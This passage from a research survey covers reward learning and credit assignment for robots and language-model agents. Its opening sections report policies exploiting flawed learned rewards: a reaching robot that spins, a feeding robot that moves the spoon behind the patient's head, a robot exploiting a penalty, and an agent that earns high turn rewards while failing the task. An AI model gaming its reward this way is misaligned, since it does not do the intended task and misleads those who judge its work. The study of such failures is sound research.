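|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm worked correctly. In the reaching task, it found the bad policy because the learned reward gave that policy a score of 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Each model trained on many comparisons (52,326), but that is the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form, so the comparisons apparently covered few distinct episodes.

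The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training episodes, and the robot could spin much faster than it did in any of them. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to give more reward as the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's decreased. That difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth. The scratching robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

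The study then isolated several causes:

- Irrelevant inputs. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. The more of these inputs the researchers removed, the better the robot did. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant to the task.
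- Noisy labels. Performance fell sharply when the script sometimes made mistakes, discounted the early part of an episode or skipped pairs of bad episodes. It also fell when the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, although such noise is useful in theory.
- Missing inputs. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.
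- Complicated conditions. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, moves far enough and doesn't press too hard. The model had all the necessary measurements but didn't learn the combination, even with more data and a larger network. Adding an input that directly indicated a successful scratch improved performance greatly.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to predict these problems. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. The researchers also tried penalising the robot for leaving the situations in the training data, but it learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse. Collecting new comparisons during training is the more promising remedy. Hindsight PRIOR did this, which may partly explain why it tolerated flipped labels so well.

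### Progress rewards on physical robots

The main systems of 2025 and 2026 for physical robots predict progress, meaning how much of the task the robot has completed, instead of asking people to compare episodes. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such predictions can show when the robot is undoing its earlier work, which a signal at the end of the episode can't.

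The cheapest progress label is elapsed time. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration gets 0.5, and nobody has to annotate anything. This works badly when the same job takes longer on some occasions than on others. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that a fully flattened T-shirt could be labelled anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They therefore had people mark where each stage of the folding began and ended in 700 demonstrations, 200 of them in fine detail. If stage k takes up an average share ᾱ_k of an episode, the label for a frame a fraction τ of the way through that stage is

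$$y = \bar\alpha_1 + \dots + \bar\alpha_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau$$

If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 40%, every newly flattened shirt gets 0.5, however long the flattening took.

Demonstrations contain few failures, so SARM also trains on parts of videos played backwards and labeled with falling progress, a technique from an earlier system, ReWiND. Without these reversed clips, SARM's model overestimated progress in real attempts and failed to detect mistakes.

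SARM used its rewards on a physical robot to set how strongly training imitated each moment in a 200-hour set of human demonstrations, with more weight on moments followed by a rise in predicted progress. The robot then folded 10 of 12 T-shirts that started flat and 8 of 12 that started crumpled, a job that takes a person one to three minutes. With ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations, it folded 1 flat shirt and no crumpled ones, and with the same weighting based on ReWiND's rewards, it folded 6 and 3. This is strong evidence that SARM's rewards identified useful steps, but the robot wasn't trained to maximise them, so training didn't encourage it to exploit their flaws. SARM used its rewards for reinforcement learning only in simulation.

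### Comparisons without human judges

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combine progress labels with comparisons. Their training set has more than a million episodes from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Successful episodes get progress labels based on elapsed time. Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress in failed episodes, so the software uses those episodes in comparisons, which it builds without new human judgments. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, an episode of the requested task with one of a different task, or a video with a partly reversed copy. It cuts each video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue.

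One part of the model's network predicts progress after each frame, and another predicts which of two videos is better. The comparisons affect the progress predictions only because both parts share the rest of the network; the model doesn't turn comparisons into step rewards by summing. In a test on new robots and scenes, the rank correlation between the model's final rewards and the true quality of the episodes was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed episodes also added. In simulation, better rankings also led the robot to learn faster.

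Liang and colleagues then used Robometer's rewards for reinforcement learning on a physical arm, starting from π₀, a general-purpose robot policy. Within 45 minutes of practice, the success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85%. With rewards from RoboReward, a competing model, it reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

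On a physical robot, RoboReward often gave the maximum score for behaviour unrelated to the task, such as picking up the wrong object. The system then treated the task as finished, ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

A third project, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested progress rewards on longer tasks. It replaced SARM's task-specific stages with 21 types of action, such as pouring or pulling, that occur in many tasks. One network learned to recognise these actions from about 66 hours of labelled video. Another uses the recognised action to predict how much of the episode remains. People also annotated about 100 of the robot's attempts, in a single round, so that the model would recognise the robot's typical mistakes.

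Two physical robot arms then practised folding shorts, which took 60 to 180 seconds in the demonstrations, and wiping a whiteboard within two minutes. All the versions started from the same policy, which had already learned from demonstrations with SARM2's rewards. These are the numbers of successful attempts after three rounds of practice:

| Reward during practice | Shorts, starting flat | Shorts, starting crumpled | Whiteboard |
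|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success or failure only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer, adapted to the tasks | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

With so few trials, each of SARM2's leads over Robometer could be due to chance, although all three results favor SARM2. The comparison also comes from SARM2's own developers. The result for crumpled shorts suggests that a verdict on the whole attempt gives too little information to learn from when flattening alone takes about three minutes. SARM2's version still used that verdict as a second training signal alongside the step rewards, which should limit the damage from wrong progress estimates.

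### Progress that isn't real

Labels based on elapsed time rise steadily, so a model trained on them may predict progress when nothing useful is happening. *Event2Reward* (2026) points out that a robot can then earn positive rewards while it is stuck or undoing its own work. Its alternative uses a dataset of annotated events selected from about 100,000 recordings of physical robots, including poor and failed attempts. Its tests include six tasks on physical robot arms.

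Robots can also receive undeserved rewards in unfamiliar states. To guard against this, *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) estimates progress both forwards and backwards, and gives the estimates less weight when they disagree, as they tend to in such states. This check would not detect an error that affects both estimates equally.

*ProgAgent* (2026) uses predicted progress as a potential for reward shaping. It also trains its model to avoid false alarms in states that look familiar but that the robot hasn't explored. Shaping is safe even with poor progress estimates, but only if the robot also gets an accurate reward for the result. In Robometer's experiments on the physical arm, the same model supplied the progress rewards and decided when the task was done. If such a model mistakes the wrong object for the right one, there is no independent check to correct the error.

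## Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents usually have the independent check that Robometer's arm lacked. In a simulated shop, for example, a program compares the purchase with the request and returns success or failure. Most research on credit assignment for these agents therefore assumes a reliable result for each episode and studies how training should divide the credit among its steps. The main methods divide it without the step judgments that AgentPRM and TRCA rely on.

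### Equal credit for every step

The usual baseline is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each episode's score with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the shopping agent makes four attempts. In episode 1, it searches, opens the right product, picks a size and buys. In episode 2, it opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one, picks a size and buys. In episodes 3 and 4, it opens the wrong product, picks a size and buys. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. So every step of episodes 1 and 2, even the wrong click in episode 2, gets an advantage of +1, and every step of episodes 3 and 4 gets −1.

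If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is 0. If only one succeeds, each of its steps gets an advantage of +1.73, and each step in the other three attempts gets −0.58.

Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained with one score per episode gradually became repetitive, because the score was too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones.

### Comparing actions from the same state

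All four episodes pass through the same results page, so training can compare what the agent did there. This is the idea behind GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built on top of GRPO. The software finds every visit to the same state across the attempts. It gives each visit the discounted final score, γ^(T−t)R, where T − t is the number of steps left, and compares that number with the other visits to the state:

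$$A(a_t) = A^E + \omega A^S, \qquad A^S = \frac{\gamma^{T-t}R - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

Here A^E is the GRPO advantage of the episode, the mean and standard deviation in A^S cover the visits to that state, and ω is 1. With γ = 0.95, the four shopping episodes give these credits:

| Action | Episodes | Episode part (GRPO) | Step part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 1, 2 | +1, +1 | +0.88, +0.88 |
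| Open the wrong product | 2, 3, 4 | +1, −1, −1 | +0.68, −1.22, −1.22 |
| Go back from the wrong product | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Pick a size for the wrong product | 3, 4 | −1, −1 | −0.71, −0.71 |

The wrong click in episode 2 still gets a positive total of 1.68 because the agent recovered. But opening the wrong product now averages −0.92 over the three times it occurs, instead of −0.33, and opening the right one averages 1.88 instead of 1.

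Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using eight attempts per task. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the smaller model succeeded 86.1% of the time with GiGPO and 72.8% with GRPO, and the larger model 90.2% and 77.6%. On WebShop, the smaller model succeeded 67.4% of the time with GiGPO and 56.8% with GRPO, and the larger model 75.2% and 66.1%. These figures come from a version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which they found better on the harder tasks. Dividing inflates the updates from groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Performance dropped when they removed either the episode part or the step part. The extra computation took about half a second in a training iteration of about six minutes.

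In ALFWorld, over 65% of states occurred more than once. Early in training, this was partly because the agent went round in loops. Exact repeats should be much rarer in software repair, where each edit changes the files. If no state repeats, the step part is 0 and the method reduces to GRPO.

Two visits to the same page may also differ in ways the page doesn't show. For example, one agent may have already read and rejected the first product, while another has just arrived. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to visits with a similar history, and adds credit for progress over the next two steps. With the same two sizes of Qwen2.5, the method beat GRPO by 12.3 to 21.6 points on ALFWorld and by 5.5 to 18.5 points on WebShop, depending on the model and the variant. Weighting all visits equally lowered the smaller model's score by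 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop, so weighting by history helps, but most of the gain over GRPO has other sources.

### Judging actions once the outcome is known

A different way to find the important steps is to ask how much more likely an action looks in hindsight. If the agent opens the right product half the time, but did so in every successful episode, success doubles the probability of that action. The search happens in every episode, so success doesn't change its probability. The ratio of the two probabilities,

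$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

is 2 for the choice of product and 1 for the search.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this 2019 idea without training a separate model. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the agent's own prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. Because π is hard to compute for free text, HCAPO divides by the average of these hindsight probabilities over the episode instead of by π.

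That substitution changes what the ratio measures. In episode 1, a model that is given the outcome should give all four actions a probability near 1, so every ratio is close to 1 and the choice of product no longer stands out. In episode 2, the wrong click might have a probability of 0.1 and the other five actions nearly 1. The average is 0.85, which gives the wrong click a ratio of 0.12 and the others 1.18. HCAPO should therefore be better at identifying detours than decisive choices. This fits the WebShop results, where agents trained with HCAPO needed about 5.8 steps per episode, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

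HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the discounted final score, standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The product is 0 for every step of a failed episode, so the method can't identify the good ones. A protective rule also stops the hindsight part from lowering the advantage of any step in a successful episode, so the wrong click in episode 2 keeps its +1 from GRPO and only misses the bonus.

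With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, 13.8 and 7.7 points more than GRPO. With the smaller model, it reached 87.0% and 68.5%, about the same as GiGPO. Tan and colleagues list GiGPO at 72.8% on WebShop with the larger model, but they leave out a version of GiGPO that scored 75.2%. Scoring the actions in hindsight took 8.3% of the training time.

*Self-Credit* has the agent identify the important turns itself, by citing them in the summary it writes whenever its context fills up. Because an agent could cite every turn, the software checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. A cited turn gets the largest bonus if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no bonus. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take many searches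 to answer, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 5.6 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

### How far to trust the credit for a single step

Step credit is noisy because it depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop. A customer wants meat snacks in a flavour called "three meat". In two episodes, the agent correctly clicks on that flavour from the same page and later buys the right item. One episode takes 8 steps. In the other, the agent wanders through more search results and takes 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short episode and −1.51 in the long one.

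AdaStep multiplies the step part by a weight that estimates how much of the variation in final scores comes from the choice of action:

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\text{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

Q(s, a) is the average discounted score after action a in state s. The second term in the denominator is the variation that remains when the agent repeats the same action. In the four shopping episodes, opening the right product from the results page led to discounted scores of 0.90 and 0.90, and opening the wrong one led to 0.81, 0 and 0. The choice of product accounts for 52% of the variance, so the weight is 0.52. In the snack example, weighting changes the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35, both positive.

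The estimate needs at least two different actions and at least two observations of each. Groups that don't meet this requirement keep the full weight of 1. This is odd for groups with only one action, because all their variation is noise and the formula implies a weight of 0. Yet giving every group that doesn't meet the requirement a weight of 0 lowered success from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop and from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld. The test changed the weights of single-action groups and groups in which each action occurs once at the same time, so it doesn't show which of them carry useful information.

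*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance by surprise instead. For each step, its method, GACA, measures how improbable the agent's own response was, per token, and divides by the average over the episode to get c_t. The advantage is then

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

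A step of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and a step twice as surprising gets all of it. The reasoning is that a choice probably matters when the agent could easily have acted differently. A check on 32 pairs of decisions supports part of this. Two newly sampled responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising decision of each pair and 10% of the time at the other. But surprise can also come from unusual wording, and unlike AdaStep's weight, surprise doesn't measure whether the step credit is accurate.

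### How much of the gain is real

These are the success rates in percent, with GRPO's figure first:

| Method | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 86.1 | 56.8 → 67.4 |
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 → 90.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 87.0 | 56.8 → 68.5 |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| AdaStep | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.1 → 73.7 | 38.8 → 65.2 |
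| AdaStep | Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.6 → 93.0 | 70.4 → 80.3 |
| AdaStep | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80.5 → 97.7 | 66.1 → 82.4 |
| GACA | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 96.9 | 56.8 → 81.0 |
| GACA | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 → 98.2 | 66.1 → 83.6 |

The table overstates how much the newer methods gain from better credit. HCAPO and GACA take their GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning GRPO, so any other improvement in the set-up counts as a gain from better credit. In GACA's own control, the same set-up with episode credit only reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, compared with the borrowed GRPO figure of 72.8%. More than half of the 24-point gain in the table is therefore due to something other than step credit. The GACA figure also comes from the best checkpoint evaluated during a single run of 300 updates. After 150 updates, success was 92.2%.

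The remaining gain still looks substantial. In the same controls, step credit alone reached 84.6% success, the best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and GACA, which adapts the mixture, reached 96.9%. Combining the two kinds of credit therefore helped more than adapting the mixture. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each episode lowered success to 88.5%, below the fixed mixtures near its average weight, so it seems to matter which steps get which weights.

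GRPO baselines vary just as much on WebShop. In the TRCA experiments, GRPO reached 71.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, higher than GiGPO's result with a model of that size. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ALFWorld, GiGPO and GRPO both scored 71.1%, but GiGPO led by 10 points with the 4-billion-parameter model.

A third benchmark, ScienceWorld, has agents carry out school science experiments in a text simulation. AdaStep beat GiGPO there by 9.4 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 0.5 points with the other two. ALFWorld has little room left for improvement, since Han and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash completes 96.4% of its tasks without training on them. On WebShop, the same model succeeds 49.2% of the time, well below the success rates of the small trained agents.

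### Rewards for single turns

In some tasks, individual steps can be checked before the episode ends. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer a trivia question in the next. A program could reward the search for running properly and for returning text that contained the answer, before it checked the final answer.

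They compared three ways of using these signals. With a reward for the final answer only, the agent stopped using the search tool and got 0% of the answers exactly right, worse than before training. When they added the search rewards to the final score and gave every step the same credit, it got 33.5% right. When the search rewards affected only the credit for the search turn, while the final answer affected both turns, it got 50.1% right. The last two agents received the same information, so the 16.6-point difference comes from how training assigned the credit. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, gives 50% for the method and 20–30% for its baselines.)

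The method doesn't scale to long episodes. It compares several alternatives at every turn, each from the same state, so with G alternatives and K turns it needs G^(K−1) episodes. With eight alternatives, it needs 8 episodes for two turns, 512 for four and about 134 million for ten.

For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues used PPO, which learns a value network instead of comparing alternatives. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each turn of a search agent that could take up to four turns. The agent averaged 44.7% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 43.2% for PPO trained on the outcome alone. The gain is much smaller than in the two-turn task, partly because training on the outcome alone worked here. A variant that treated each turn as a separate training example averaged only 29.3%. It often earned high turn rewards but low outcome rewards, like the video-editing agent that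 kept looking at footage.

### When data can show what a step did

None of these experiments measures a step's effect directly. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 56 mainly contribute a new way of assigning credit, and the other 13 supply closely related tools. Thirty-one of the 56 deal with agents or with both agents and reasoning, 21 with reasoning alone, and 4 with several agents working together. Zhang also sets out the conditions such a method must meet to identify a step's true effect.

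To estimate a step's effect, a researcher can restore the exact situation before the step, let the agent take the original action in one copy and an alternative in another, and then continue both under the same rules. Zhang proves that the average difference in final score is an unbiased estimate of the effect, which is relative to the chosen alternative, the policy that continues and the judge that scores the result. The researcher has to restore everything that matters, including the website's database and any hidden state in the software, not just the text fed to the model.

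The other result is a warning about logs. Suppose a picture on the product page shows whether a shoe runs small, but the text log leaves pictures out. The agent orders a larger size when the shoe runs small and the usual size otherwise, and each case occurs half the time. Every customer is happy. Two different worlds would produce this log:

- In one, the larger size always fits well enough, but the usual size fails whenever the shoe runs small. Ordering the larger size is better by 0.5 on average.
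- In the other, the usual size always stretches to fit, but the larger size fails whenever the shoe is true to size. Ordering the larger size is worse by 0.5 on average.

The log contains the same actions and scores in both worlds, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether ordering the larger size helps or hurts, even with more episodes.

GiGPO falls between these two cases. It compares different actions taken from what looks like the same state, which is valid only if nothing hidden influences both the action and the result. This condition can fail when the histories leading to that state differ, a problem Han and colleagues try to correct for. HCAPO's ratio, like the scores of a judge or a process reward model, is a prediction of a step's importance. Zhang argues that researchers should test such predictions against real interventions before calling them causal.

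### From success checks to human comparisons

Most of the experiments in this section start from a program that checks success or from a known correct answer. None trained an agent on people's rankings of coding, computer-use or dialogue episodes. The dialogue study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, started from people's ratings of whole conversations, but its chatbot improved only with extra information about single turns. iStar's negotiations had no checkable answer, but GPT-4o, not people, judged them.

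The calculations in GRPO and GiGPO are easy to adapt to human comparisons, because both methods need only a score for each episode, which a Bradley–Terry model or a simple count of wins can supply. Human rankings have an advantage when every attempt in a group fails, as happened in most groups before training in the TRCA experiments, because people can still say which failure came closest to success.

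The same property becomes a problem when the episodes are equally good. Suppose judges compare each pair among four identical episodes once and have to pick a winner. Four episodes can't share the six wins equally, so their scores are never all equal. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns these chance differences into advantages as large as those from two real successes and two real failures. A program would have given all four episodes the same score and produced no update. Allowing ties would reduce this effect, as would leaving out the division, which one version of GiGPO does.

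Errors in the verdicts also slow learning. If half the episodes are good and a random 12% of the verdicts are wrong, the average difference in credit between good and bad steps shrinks to 76% of its true size. The agent then needs about 1.7 times as many episodes to measure the difference equally well. It needs about 6 times as many if 30% of the verdicts are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are. GiGPO's step comparisons are especially vulnerable because they often use fewer than ten visits to a state. AdaStep should be less affected, because inconsistent judges add to the variation that remains when the agent repeats an action, which would automatically reduce the weight on step credit. A bias that the judges share is more dangerous, because the formula would treat it as a real difference between actions. For example, if judges like episodes that end with a confident summary, writing one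 will look like a valuable step.

Some parts of these methods depend on a defined goal. HCAPO gives the model a description of success, but "the customer preferred this episode" is a much vaguer hint than a completed purchase, and the model would have to infer what the customer liked. GiGPO uses discounting to give a direct route more credit than a detour, but methods that learn from human preferences usually don't discount. Without discounting, the wrong click in episode 2 would get the same step credit as the right one, unless people rated the episode lower for being slow.

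Human time is the largest obstacle. Han and colleagues trained for 150 iterations, with 16 tasks per iteration and eight attempts per task, for a total of 19,200 episodes. Showing each episode to a person once, in pairs, would take 9,600 comparisons, or 800 hours at five minutes each. Shopping episodes are short, but the software-repair episodes from the first section average 131,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, and reading one at 250 words a minute would take more than six hours. In practice, people would judge the finished result or a summary and miss much of what the agent did along the way. A reward model trained on fewer comparisons would have to score the remaining episodes, and the agent could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

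Zhang's result about restored states suggests a better use of limited human time. A developer can save the state of a simulated shop or a code repository before a doubtful step, then let the agent continue in two different ways. Both episodes are identical up to that step, so a judge who knows the situation has to read only what follows. Repeating these comparisons with judges from the same pool would measure how people value the step itself, at least for that agent and that alternative. The method works only where the developer can restore the state, and it does not show which of an episode's dozens of steps are worth judging.
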